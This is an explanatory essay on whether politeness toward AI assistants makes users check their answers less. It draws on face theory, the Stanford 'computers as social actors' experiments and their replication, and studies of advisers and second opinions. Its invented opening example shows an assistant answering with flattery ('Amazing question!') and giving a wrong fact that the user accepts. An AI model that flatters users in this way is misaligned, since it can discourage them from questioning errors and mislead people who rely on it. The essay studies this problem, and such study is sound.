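# Whether politeness toward AI assistants keeps users from checking them

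## The claim and the ideas behind it

AI assistants answer questions and help with tasks in conversation, and many people write to them much as they would write to a colleague, with greetings and thanks. People often avoid asking a colleague "are you sure about that?" because the question can sting. The politeness claim is that users show the same restraint with assistants, and so question and double-check them less than they should.

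Suppose a user asks an assistant which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The reply opens with "Amazing question!", names Asian elephants, gives some links and ends with a friendly offer to explore the subject further. The user faintly remembers reading about dolphins but feels awkward bringing that up after such a cheerful answer, so the user types "thanks!" and puts elephants into tomorrow's talk. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. This user is invented, but participants in an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) saw the same question, wrong answer and opening compliment.

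The politeness claim explains this user's silence in five steps:

1. Users treat the assistant as a social partner.
2. They therefore apply the norms of politeness to it.
3. Under those norms, checking what it says is a slight.
4. To avoid the slight, users check less.
5. They therefore accept more of its errors.

Any of these steps can be false even if the others are true. For example, someone may thank an assistant every day and still see nothing rude in asking it for a source, in which case step 3 is false for that person. Evidence for one step therefore supports only that step, and no experiment so far has tested all of them together.

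Researchers in human–computer interaction call step 1 "computers as social actors", the thesis that people apply social rules to computers even while knowing that they are machines. The classic evidence for this is a set of Stanford experiments from 1999, in which people judged a computer more kindly when that computer itself asked them to judge it. The thesis is weaker than anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human, because a person can apologise to a machine without thinking that it minds.

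### Face, and how heavily a question threatens it

If checking is a slight, it hurts what the sociologist Erving Goffman called face. In a 1955 essay reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), Goffman defined face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. A doctor who recommends a treatment is claiming to be competent, and a patient who asks for proof puts that claim in doubt.

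Goffman thought that people in conversation protect each other's face as well as their own. They leave unsaid the facts that would contradict someone, and they overlook small failures. Everyone goes along with everyone else's account of themselves for the time being, without necessarily believing it, which Goffman called a "working" acceptance. This consideration can cost people money, as when a street salesman stakes so much on a sale that a reluctant customer buys to spare him embarrassment. It also depends on rank. Goffman repeats a senior civil servant's cynical doctrine that a junior clerk's feelings count for nothing when the public interest requires a dismissal, while a Permanent Secretary's are "a principal element in the situation".

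In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a general model of polite speech on this idea, working mainly from three unrelated languages, Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language) and English. They distinguish positive face, the want to have others' approval, from negative face, the want to act without others getting in the way. A face-threatening act is anything said or done that puts either at risk, such as correcting someone. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary replies that France has no king, Peter loses some face. He avoids that if she makes up a plausible age, but he goes on believing that France has a king.

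Mary has other options, and so does the user with the elephants. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, sets out Brown and Levinson's ranking, which runs from the most threatening way of performing such an act to the least. For a doubtful answer about elephants it might go like this:

- say it baldly ("That's wrong");
- say it with a show of solidarity ("Let's get this one right, shall we look again?");
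- say it with deference ("Sorry, could you possibly double-check that?");
- only hint at it ("Funny, I had dolphins in my head");
- say nothing.

Only the last of these leaves the error unchallenged. A user who types the deferential version is polite and still checks the answer. This makes step 4 harder to establish than it looks, because politeness mostly changes how people question each other, and they drop the question only when the threat is serious enough.

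Brown and Levinson had a formula for how heavy it is. For an act *x* by a speaker *S* toward a hearer *H*,

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

where *W* is the weight of the threat, *D* the social distance between the two, *P* the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* the imposition, meaning how serious the speaker's culture takes that kind of act to be. They presented the sum as an approximation, as Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, points out. Nobody has measured these quantities for assistants. The numbers below are made up, on a scale from 0 to 5, and serve only to show how the formula works when the act is "Are you sure?"

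| Who or what hears the question | Distance | Power | Imposition | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor at a first appointment | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| A colleague of equal rank | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| A chatbot, as a helpful stranger | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| A chatbot, as a tool without face | – | – | – | 0 |

In Brown and Levinson's account, speakers weigh the threat against how much they want to get the point across. Suppose a speaker wants an answer badly enough to accept a weight of 8. As a patient, that person would keep quiet, but they would happily question the colleague and the chatbot. This result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. A chatbot cannot discharge a patient or block a promotion, so its power term should be low, and on this theory it should be one of the easier things to contradict. Politeness could still silence users in two cases. The user may see the assistant as an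 authority, which raises *P*, or may care so little about the answer that even a weight of 6 is too much. The second case is quite plausible for a fact about elephants, but it would mean that politeness silences users mainly where errors do little harm.

The formula also leaves open whether a chatbot has any face for a question to threaten. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) holds that it has none, and that politeness toward chatbots is unnecessary because they lack the social needs that would make them less cooperative after a rude message. That is surely right about the machine, but the weight of a threat depends on what the speaker thinks is at stake, and speakers can grant face to things that have none. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite work by Lumer and colleagues (2023) in which people used face-saving moves even with robots. That finding is relevant to step 2 as evidence that people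 soften their wording, though they can still challenge an answer while doing so.

One could write the disagreement into the formula by multiplying the sum by a factor *f*, which Brown and Levinson did not include, for how much face the user grants the hearer, with 1 for a person and 0 for a tool. An assistant's persona is the character and manner its designers give it. A warm persona should reduce social distance, which makes questions easier to ask, but it may also make the assistant seem more like a person, which makes them harder. For example, if *f* is 0.2 and the distance is 3, a neutral chatbot gives a weight of 0.2 × (3 + 0 + 3) = 1.2. If warmth cuts the distance to 1, the weight falls to 0.8 when *f* stays at 0.2, but rises to 2.4 when *f* rises to 0.6. So we can't tell from politeness theory alone whether a friendlier assistant gets more questions or fewer.

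### Three ways to check, and the gap between trust and reliance

"Checking", or verification, covers three kinds of act, only some of which the assistant can see. An outside check tests the answer where the assistant can't see it, for example in a web search, a book or a different chatbot. An open challenge questions, corrects or contradicts the assistant within the conversation. A re-query asks the assistant the same thing again, either in new words or with a request to reconsider. Re-queries are hard to classify when counting checks, because "please reconsider" signals doubt about as clearly as a challenge does, while a reworded question can look like simple curiosity.

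It also matters whether the claim is about what users believe or what they do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the AI's answer, whatever the user believes about it. Trust and reliance usually go together. According to the review's abstract, people respond to technology socially, and trust guides reliance when a system is too complicated to understand fully.

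The politeness claim is about users who rely on an answer they do not quite trust, like the user in the example. Someone who believed the assistant completely would have no challenge to hold back. Researchers can therefore look for users who report doubt, say nothing to the assistant and then use the answer.

Step 5 needs its own evidence, even if someone proves step 4. Goffman's "working" acceptance was mostly lip service, and a guest who nods along to a host's dubious story does not have to repeat it as fact. A user can likewise thank the assistant and quietly leave the elephants out. Politeness would then have suppressed a challenge without causing overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers. (Underreliance means rejecting right ones.) More checking also doesn't always reduce errors. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) on false news, in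 which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

Research on cockpits and control rooms has two older terms for relying too much on machines. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Automation bias means relying on a decision aid instead of examining the evidence oneself, and so following its bad advice or missing a problem because it raised no alarm. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and traced them to where people direct their attention, not to manners. Politeness is a different reason for not checking, because the polite user thinks of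 it and decides against it, while the complacent operator never thinks of it.

### Other reasons for letting an answer pass

Low rates of checking are weak evidence that politeness is the cause, because at least four other things would also produce them. Yazan and colleagues gather earlier findings relevant to each.

One idea behind the claim is trust. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) and He and colleagues (2025) are cited for the finding that people who start out trusting automation more scrutinize its output less. Some of that trust may be well placed, since an assistant that is right nearly every time gives its users little reason to check a trivial answer.

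Another reason people may not check an assistant's answers is to save effort. Liang and colleagues (2025) had people use both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. They did no better with the chatbot, but they clicked less, spent less time and felt more successful. In an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025), people who used ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and their choices were no worse. Checking everything would be impractical, because Joko and colleagues (2025) found that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contained a claim worth checking.

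The polish of the answers can also keep users from checking them, because language models produce false statements that read just like true ones. Some participants in a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025) described a chatbot as more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that people believe information more readily, and are worse at spotting its inaccuracies, when it comes as conversation than when it comes as static, Wikipedia-style text. This resembles a politeness effect because the conversational form makes people less critical in both cases, but here it does so by making the content more convincing, not by making people worry about anyone's feelings.

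The remaining explanation is that users lack knowledge. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that people with expertise in AI know more about where such systems go wrong. A user who has never heard that an assistant can invent facts has no reason to look for invented ones. Other users know this but cannot tell a good source from a bad one.

Trust in the assistant, polished answers and ignorance of the technology mostly keep users from doubting an answer. Politeness, the effort of checking and not knowing how to check can keep users who already have doubts from checking. An experimenter can separate these two groups of causes by asking people how sure they were of an answer before they moved on. It is harder to tell whether a doubting user failed to check out of politeness or laziness.

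### A test that could tell them apart

Comparing open challenges, such as asking the assistant "are you sure?", with outside checks, such as searching the web, can help separate politeness from trust and saved effort. An outside check can't give offence because the assistant doesn't see it. If users hold back out of politeness, they should challenge the assistant less but search the web as much as before. They may even search more, since a search lets them settle the doubt without a confrontation. Goffman noted that people often use go-betweens for delicate matters, and a search engine can serve the same purpose. Trust should reduce both kinds of checking. The wish to save effort should also reduce both, but it should reduce outside checks more, because opening a new tab and reading three pages takes more work than typing a short question.

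| If this is what holds users back | Open challenges | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | fall | stay level or rise |
| Trust | fall | fall |
| Saved effort | fall | fall further |
| Polished answers | fall | fall |
| Lack of knowledge | fall | fall |

This test needs to compare two versions of an assistant that give the same answers at the same length, one with a more person-like manner than the other. Counting both kinds of check for a single assistant and seeing which is rarer would be a mistake, because users have a good reason besides politeness to take their doubts elsewhere. An assistant that has just got something wrong may well do so again.

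Suppose that a plain version and a person-like version of an assistant each give 100 wrong answers. Users of the plain version openly challenge 20 of them and look up 20. If users of the person-like version challenge only 8 but still look up 20, only challenges have fallen, and politeness is the natural explanation. If they challenge 10 and look up 10, both have halved, and it is more likely that the assistant's manner made them trust it. Differences in effort explain little, since typing and searching take the same effort with both versions. Where the two kinds of check start at different levels, the comparison should use proportions, since a fall from 40 to 20 and a fall from 10 to 5 are both halvings. Yazan and colleagues recorded the data needed for this comparison, the messages that participants sent to a warm or a neutral chatbot and the web pages they opened, although a message to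 a chatbot is not necessarily a challenge.

One older result fits the politeness explanation poorly. Abbaschian cites Corti and Gillespie (2016) for the finding that people are less likely to start a repair (an attempt to sort out a misunderstanding) when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. If fear of giving offence were the main obstacle, people should start more repairs with a known machine than with a person, because there is less risk of offending it. Perhaps people expect less of a machine and don't think the repair is worth the trouble. Still, sorting out what someone meant is different from disputing a fact, so this result is only a hint.

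The test assumes that an unseen check carries no social risk, but manners may be too automatic for that to be true. Goffman observed that face-saving practices often become habitual, whether or not people know what the practices achieve. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews criticism, much of it from scholars of Japanese, that Brown and Levinson made politeness far too calculating. In Japanese, even saying "Today is Saturday" requires choosing a verb form that marks the relation between the speakers, whatever the speaker hopes to gain from the conversation. *How To Do Things With Prompts* mentions habit as one possible reason why people say please to chatbots that have no use for it. People who grew up with the rule that one does not check up on those who are trying to help may feel uneasy searching behind the assistant's back, just as some patients feel disloyal when they look up a diagnosis on the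 way home. Their manners would suppress both open and unseen checks, so the test could not distinguish their politeness from trust.

A fall in open challenges alone would therefore be good evidence for politeness, but an equal fall in open challenges and private searches would not rule out the habitual version. Testing that version would require measuring trust and doubt separately, then comparing users with equal trust in the assistant and equal doubt about the answer to see whether the more polite ones search less. There is some reason to expect that they don't. The habits Goffman described apply when another person is there to be embarrassed, and a search in another window happens outside that encounter. Habit explains very well why someone types "sorry" to a machine, but it is much less clear that it would keep the same person from running a search.

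## The Stanford experiments on politeness to computers

The best-known evidence that people are polite to machines comes from the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues. They started from the fact that people give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about himself or herself than to a third party who asks the same question. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) use their own book as an example. If one of them phoned a reader to ask about it, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might give another caller a less flattering answer. If people treat machines the same way, they should rate a computer more highly when it asks about its own performance than when a second computer asks about it.

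### A lesson, a test and a questionnaire

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested this in two studies of 30 people each. In the first, students took a lesson from a computer that displayed only text. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as "43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date", and after each one they marked how much they already knew about it. Everyone saw the same facts in the same order, but the students believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit them from a stock of 1,000, which made the lesson feel like an exchange.

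The students then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The computer went through the answers one by one, told every student that the same 8 were correct, and praised its own teaching. After a question about teenagers and rock music, for example, it displayed a message saying that it had provided very useful facts and had therefore "performed extremely well". The researchers included this self-praise to make it obvious that the polite response would be to agree, as when a teacher says "I thought that went well, didn't you?"

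Finally, the students rated the lesson and the marking on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "accurate", "friendly" and "warm". Ten students did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. People may answer differently on a screen than on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. Comparing the two computer groups avoids this problem because both answered on a screen.

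The students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it higher ratings than either of the other groups did, and their ratings varied less. The second study used computers with voices and had the same result. Nass and his colleagues took the smaller variation as a sign of white lies, since polite compliments tend to vary less than honest opinions.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), which later repeated the text study, gives the original averages as 5.6 for the same computer and 4.5 for the different one. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) The effect size, an omega-squared of 0.36, means that about 36% of the variation in these ratings was associated with which computer was asking, a very large effect for such a slight change. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, so even the polite students gave only moderate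 ratings.

### Politeness without noticing it

The students had little reason to mistake the first computer for a person. It had no face or voice, and its messages referred to it as "this computer" instead of "I" and never suggested that it had feelings. The students used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs. People in these experiments firmly denied that they had been polite to a machine.

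Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained this by arguing that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". Certain cues trigger habits, such as being polite or returning a favour, and people follow them without considering whether they make sense with a machine. Nass and Moon held that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate courtesy could explain the results. Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary explanation, which Heyselaar summarises: for nearly all of human history, only living things, and mostly people, behaved socially, so human brains still respond automatically to anything that sends similar signals.

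This account is hard to test by asking people, because someone who denies being polite may be telling the truth or may have been polite without noticing. But researchers can check whether lifelong computer users are as polite to computers as beginners are. If the account is right, they should be, because Reeves and Nass claimed to have found these responses in every group they tested.

The theory also implies that users of AI assistants may not notice when politeness keeps them from checking an answer. The user in the elephant example felt awkward about mentioning dolphins, but a mindlessly polite user might feel no awkwardness, type "thanks!" and move on. A survey that asked people whether they hold back questions to be polite would miss that user.

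### Other explanations for the kind ratings

One objection is that the students may have been polite to whoever programmed the computer. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) reports two replies from Nass and Reeves. First, participants said they had not thought about a programmer. Second, in experiments where people treated two computers as separate individuals, they later said they had assumed that the same programmer was behind both. The second reply is stronger, because people who were being polite to one programmer should have been equally polite at both computers.

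Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the objection directly. Everyone had the same interaction, but some participants believed they were dealing with a computer and others with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. Chiasson describes a similar experiment in which people who had the programmer in mind found the computer less friendly and less effective. So people don't seem to think of the programmer unless told to, and thinking of the programmer doesn't seem to make them kinder.

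The setting is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sending students to another room to rate the computer they had just used suggests that somebody wants an independent opinion. The same questionnaire looks more like the last part of the lesson when it appears on the original computer, right after that computer has praised its own performance. Students in both groups may have given the answers they thought were wanted, without being polite to the machine. The Stanford design can't separate these explanations, because moving to another computer changes both which computer presents the questions and what the questionnaire seems to be for.

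An experiment with an animated on-screen character, Max, partly solved this problem. After a ten-minute conversation with Max, 63 people evaluated the character in one of three ways: Max questioned them, they filled in a paper questionnaire while facing Max, or they filled one in elsewhere. They were kinder when Max asked the questions than when they answered on paper in the same room. Both of these groups stayed with Max, so the difference came from being asked by Max. The researchers also ruled out that participants had been thinking of a programmer. However, this comparison brought back the difference between paper and computer that the second Stanford machine had removed.

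The Stanford studies also had no human tutor, so they didn't test whether people are as polite to a computer as to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to please an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer.

The samples were also small. With ten people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the real difference were half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, a study this small would detect it less than one time in five. When it did, chance would have made the measured difference much larger than the real one. Heyselaar's figures for the original study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 points for the difference in ratings. The voice study makes a pure fluke less likely, but it was just as small and came from the same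 team.

The finding that polite ratings were more uniform is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated how much the students in each group disagreed on each adjective, then treated the 21 adjectives as independent observations, even though the same ten students had rated all of them. Two unusually critical students in one group could have increased the disagreement on nearly every adjective.

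### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have had mixed results. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, gave 25 people who had never used a handheld organiser seven tasks to do on one of four organisers or a smartphone. Participants mentioned fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present than when it was absent, the opposite of what politeness would produce. Their opinions depended much more on how well they had done with the device than on whether it was there. The evidence is thin, with about five people per device, but Goldstein and colleagues suggest that politeness may depend on how well the tasks go, in which case people may be less polite to a device they have just struggled to use.

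Chiasson tried the experiment on adults and children, using a lesson about animals, and compared answers given on the same computer with answers given on paper. The adults' overall averages were not really different, at 3.70 out of 5 on the computer and 3.65 on paper. The children gave high ratings in both cases, but they rated the computer itself higher when they answered on it (4.49) than when they answered on paper (4.03). Their opinions of the lesson, the marking and themselves did not differ significantly. In a companion experiment, adults thought better of a computer when it praised their work, so people can apparently enjoy a computer's praise without feeling obliged to return it.

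A German experiment gave 108 people a lesson about Canada on a borrowed smartphone. People who answered on that phone rated it almost the same as people who answered on another borrowed phone of the same model, so the comparison closest to Stanford's did not reproduce its result. Ratings were significantly lower only when people answered on their own phones. Most of that drop came from 17 people who felt especially close to their phones. They gave the borrowed phone an average of 5.60 out of 10, compared with 7.86 from the people who answered on the phone that gave the lesson. The difference could equally reflect politeness to the borrowed phone or loyalty to one's own.

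Heyselaar stayed closest to the original experiment. In 2022, 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands took the same lesson about American culture on a desktop computer, with the original script, the invented test results and the computer's praise of itself. They then answered the questionnaire on that computer or on an identical one next door. Heyselaar left out the group that answered the questionnaire on paper.

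| | Original study | 2022 repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Disagreement between people, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Disagreement between people, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The effect had disappeared. The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, and a sample of 132 is large enough to rule out anything close to that. It could still have missed a small effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

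Heyselaar concludes that people treat computers as social actors only while the technology is new to them. In the early 1990s, few people had the internet at home, and students who mostly used computers for e-mail and word processing had never used one that commented on its own teaching. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* fits this explanation. It reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but an effect in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Familiarity could explain the difference, though older people may also have stricter manners. Either way, the difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone automatically treats computers as social actors.

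The original result may also have been partly luck. Heyselaar's study was the first direct repetition, so nobody knows whether an exact repetition in 1995 would have reproduced the result. The 2022 findings can't show whether the effect faded over thirty years or was never as large as first reported.

Heyselaar raises another possibility, that people now assume their devices are all connected. Participants who thought the first computer could see what they typed into the second may have been polite on both. The table offers a little support for this, because both averages from 2022 match those of the polite Stanford students, not the candid ones. But these are different people in a different country, and perhaps the Dutch participants simply liked the lesson more. If Heyselaar is right, this matters for AI assistants, because a web search feels private only to users who believe the assistant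 can't see it.

None of these rating experiments used an assistant built on a language model. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) expect people to treat chatbots as social actors because the technology is still emerging and gives stronger social cues than a desktop computer. But the novelty may be wearing off, since about 66% of the 327 students in their sample, nearly all native German speakers, already had extensive or very extensive experience with chatbots.

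Petrasch and Jucks tested whether people expect a chatbot to understand sarcasm. In one scenario, a student asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will be open, hurries there and finds it shut. She tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants who knew what had happened tended to expect the chatbot to notice the sarcasm and reply accordingly, although nobody had told it that the cafeteria was closed. This is some evidence that people treat chatbots as social partners, but not that they avoid criticizing them. It also suggests another way for errors to go unchallenged, since a user who hints at a mistake may believe that the assistant has understood when it has taken the hint as thanks.

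### From ratings to checking

Rating a computer is very different from checking its facts, and the Stanford students never had to decide whether to look something up. The computer's marking was made up, because the test questions had no objectively correct answers. The students believed that the questions did have correct answers, and the experiment gave them no chance to dispute the marking.

The adjective closest to a judgement about truth was "accurate", and the analysis combined it with the other 20, including "fun" and "warm", into a single score. Students could have raised that score by calling the computer friendlier than they thought it was, while rating its accuracy honestly. The higher average therefore doesn't show that politeness made anyone less critical of what the computer told them.

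The questionnaire also asked the students to say how competent the computer was, so they had to either criticise it or flatter it a little. A user who doubts an assistant's answer can more easily avoid criticising it by saying nothing, so politeness might suppress challenges more than it raises ratings. But it might also suppress them less, because accepting a wrong answer can do harm, while flattering a computer about a trivial lesson does not.

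The students who answered on another computer or on paper are more informative about outside checks. They had seen the same lesson and the same self-praise, but they gave the computer lower ratings than the students who answered on it directly. If mindless politeness made people reluctant to think badly of a machine, both groups' ratings should have been equally high. So if the original result is sound, students were polite only when giving their opinion to the computer they were rating. A user with the same manners might tell an assistant that its answer was very helpful and then check it in another tab.

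## Why people hesitate to check a human adviser

A lawyer writing for the State Bar of Michigan describes a client who had to decide how to divide marital assets and could lose millions by choosing badly. The lawyer went through the alternatives and recommended one. When the client still hesitated, the lawyer suggested a second opinion. Unlike the Stanford students, who criticised a computer more freely once they had moved to another machine, the client was reluctant to consult another lawyer because he did not want to seem to be second-guessing the advice he already had.

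Patients have the same worry. Cedars-Sinai's *Will My Doctor Be Offended by a Second Opinion?* (2026) lists the doctor's reaction among the biggest concerns of people considering an online second opinion from the hospital. Sah and Loewenstein (2015) note that consumers are often reluctant to seek second opinions, even when one could protect them from an adviser's conflict of interest. Schwartz, Luce and Ariely (2011) found that dental patients chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentist, though knowing a dentist longer could make patients more trusting as well as more polite.

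### A doctor with something to gain

In 2019, researchers at Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Yale described what they called insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting advice will signal distrust to the adviser. They studied it in people whose adviser had just disclosed a conflict of interest. For example, a patient who turns down a clinical trial may simply be happy with their current drug, and the doctor has no reason to take it personally. But once the doctor has mentioned receiving a fee for each patient who joins, the same refusal can sound like an accusation of corruption.

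In the first of the four experiments, 112 people imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor, played by a medical student, who recommended a clinical trial over a standard drug. Some heard an extra sentence in which the doctor disclosed a referral fee from the drug's manufacturer. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the doctor, how much they worried that saying no would make him think they considered him biased, and how likely they were to follow his advice. The disclosure lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68 and raised the worry from 2.41 to 3.13. Participants' stated likelihood of following the advice did not differ significantly, at 3.30 with the disclosure and 3.48 without it.

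The researchers suggest that two forces may have cancelled out. People who trust a doctor less are less inclined to follow the advice, but people who fear insulting the doctor feel more pressure to follow it. One can write the change in compliance as

$$\Delta C = a\,\Delta T + b\,\Delta I$$

where Δ*T* and Δ*I* are the changes in trust and in insinuation anxiety, and *a* and *b* are how much one extra point of each adds to compliance. With made-up values of 0.8 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, the result is 0.8 × (−0.34) + 0.3 × 0.72 = −0.06, a change far too small to detect with 112 people. Someone who recorded only the patients' decisions would conclude that the disclosure had done nothing, when it had made them both more suspicious and more anxious.

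But the flat result doesn't prove that the worry affected anyone's decision. If *b* were zero, compliance would fall by 0.27, which is also within the experiment's 95% confidence interval (a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.25). The statistical analysis did link trust and worry to compliance in opposite directions, but the researchers only measured the two and didn't change one while holding the other constant.

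The second experiment, with 785 people, came closer to doing that. This time the doctor recommended either an early colonoscopy, contrary to professional guidelines, or minor surgery at a distant centre instead of the nearby hospital. The doctor told one group of patients about the doctor's financial interest, and told a second group in the same words after they had learned that the law required it. A third group read about the interest on a sheet from the receptionist before the appointment, and a fourth group was not told about it.

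| Average rating, 1 to 5 | No disclosure | Doctor tells them | Doctor tells them, as the law requires | Receptionist's sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.91 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.32 |
| Insinuation anxiety | 2.28 | 2.73 | 2.78 | 2.54 |
| Wish to help the doctor | 3.10 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Likely to follow the advice | 3.73 | 3.14 | 3.25 | 2.89 |

The sheet reduced trust about as much as hearing the disclosure from the doctor did, but it caused less worry, presumably because a refusal no longer looked like a reply to something the doctor had just said. The difference in worry was significant relative to the legally required disclosure and just short of significant relative to the voluntary one. People who read the sheet were also less willing to follow the advice than people who heard the same news from the doctor. This result is the best evidence in the medical experiments that the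 worry affects decisions, and it suggests how designers of assistants could make it easier for users to doubt the advice they get. Whether the law required the doctor to disclose made little difference, so patients were not simply rewarding a doctor for volunteering the truth.

The worry was mild, however. All four groups averaged below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the average patient leaned toward denying it.

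### Fear of accusing and the wish to help

People may also follow self-interested advice as a favour to the adviser, which the researchers call the panhandler effect. A used-car salesman puts customers under this pressure when he admits he needs one more sale to keep his job. Their distrust would hardly insult him, since he expects it. But turning down a close friend who offers a car as an exceptional bargain may suggest that the friend cares more about the profit than the friendship.

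The wish to help cannot explain the pressure on patients in the second experiment, because disclosure made them less eager to help the doctor. The third experiment, with 485 university alumni, separated the two motives again by giving the doctor a career interest instead of a fee. He needed patients for a study he hoped to publish, and said either that plenty of others were eligible or that he was only a few short. Worry rose from 1.98 to 2.32 with the smaller conflict and 2.37 with the larger one, while the wish to help stayed between 2.24 and 2.29 in every group. The small difference in worry between the two conflicts is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because people in a separate check rated the conflicts similarly, at 5.42 and 5.84 out of 7. When the doctor said that he had nothing to gain, worry fell to 1.71.

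In both larger experiments, disclosure made people less likely to say they would take the advice. Loss of trust outweighed any fear of giving offence, at least when people were only imagining the doctor.

The fourth experiment used a real adviser and real money. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man offered 253 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. They could then swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. He earned 50 cents for each passenger who chose the lottery. Only 8% chose it when he gave no advice, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he recommended it and admitted that he would get a small bonus, 42% chose it, although they trusted him less. Another group heard a remark about the lottery's risk instead of the admission, and 17% of them chose the lottery, so the extra conversation doesn't account for the rise.

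The researchers had expected a stronger effect in person, because people tend to underestimate how uncomfortable it is to refuse someone to their face. But the jump to 42% on the ferry is less clear evidence of insinuation anxiety than it first appears. Reported worry rose only from 2.59 to 2.89 out of 7, which was not quite significant. One of the two questions used to measure it asked whether passengers felt uncomfortable because they suspected bias, and someone can feel that without fearing that it shows. Passengers also gave up little money by doing the man a favour, since a prize between nothing and $10 looks worth about as much as $5. Among women, 47% took the lottery after the admission and 15% after the plain recommendation, while men showed no significant difference. The women reported both more worry and more pressure to help the man, so the experiment does not show how much each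 contributed.

Participants in the four experiments could accept or reject the advice, but they had no chance to check it. Rejecting advice is a clearer sign of distrust than asking a question, since a patient can ask for evidence and then follow the recommendation. The same worry plausibly discourages questions too, as it did with the Michigan client, and some hospitals explicitly invite patients to question staff. But the experiments are about rejecting advice, so applying them to checking, as the politeness claim does, requires a further inference.

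### Advisers who do take offence

Advisers sometimes resent a second opinion. In 2026, Gerri Spassova of Monash University and Mauricio Palmeira of the University of South Florida published four experiments on how advisers react when a client also consults an AI. According to Setionago's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (2026), each had roughly 180 to 300 participants. Participants in the first experiment had worked as advisers, while those in the other three imagined advising on matters such as travel, finance or nutrition. In the finance scenario, a client received an investment recommendation and then sought advice from either another human adviser or an AI. Across the four experiments, participants were less motivated to work with clients who had gone to the AI, and judged them less competent and less warm.

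In the travel study described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America, then learning that the client had booked it through another agent, either a person or an AI. In the scenario, the same client returned a few months later to book a new trip. Participants were less willing to give time to a client who had used the AI than to one who had used a person. According to Spassova, advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves and feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. The reaction persisted when the client had used the AI only for background information.

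These comparisons measure how much more offensive it is to consult a machine than a second person. They do not measure how offensive it is to be checked at all. The travel agent had also lost a booking, which does not happen when a client only checks a recommendation. Participants were reacting to written stories rather than to clients they knew.

Earlier work by the same two researchers suggests that checking itself bothers advisers less than clients might fear. *Consulting multiple advisors* (Palmeira and Spassova, 2024) reports three studies in which advisers who knew from the start that a client was consulting someone else were as well disposed toward that client as if they had been the only adviser. They became less well disposed when they inferred that the client had rejected their advice. This fits the difference between refusing advice and questioning it, and suggests that a client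 can avoid much of the offence by mentioning the second opinion early.

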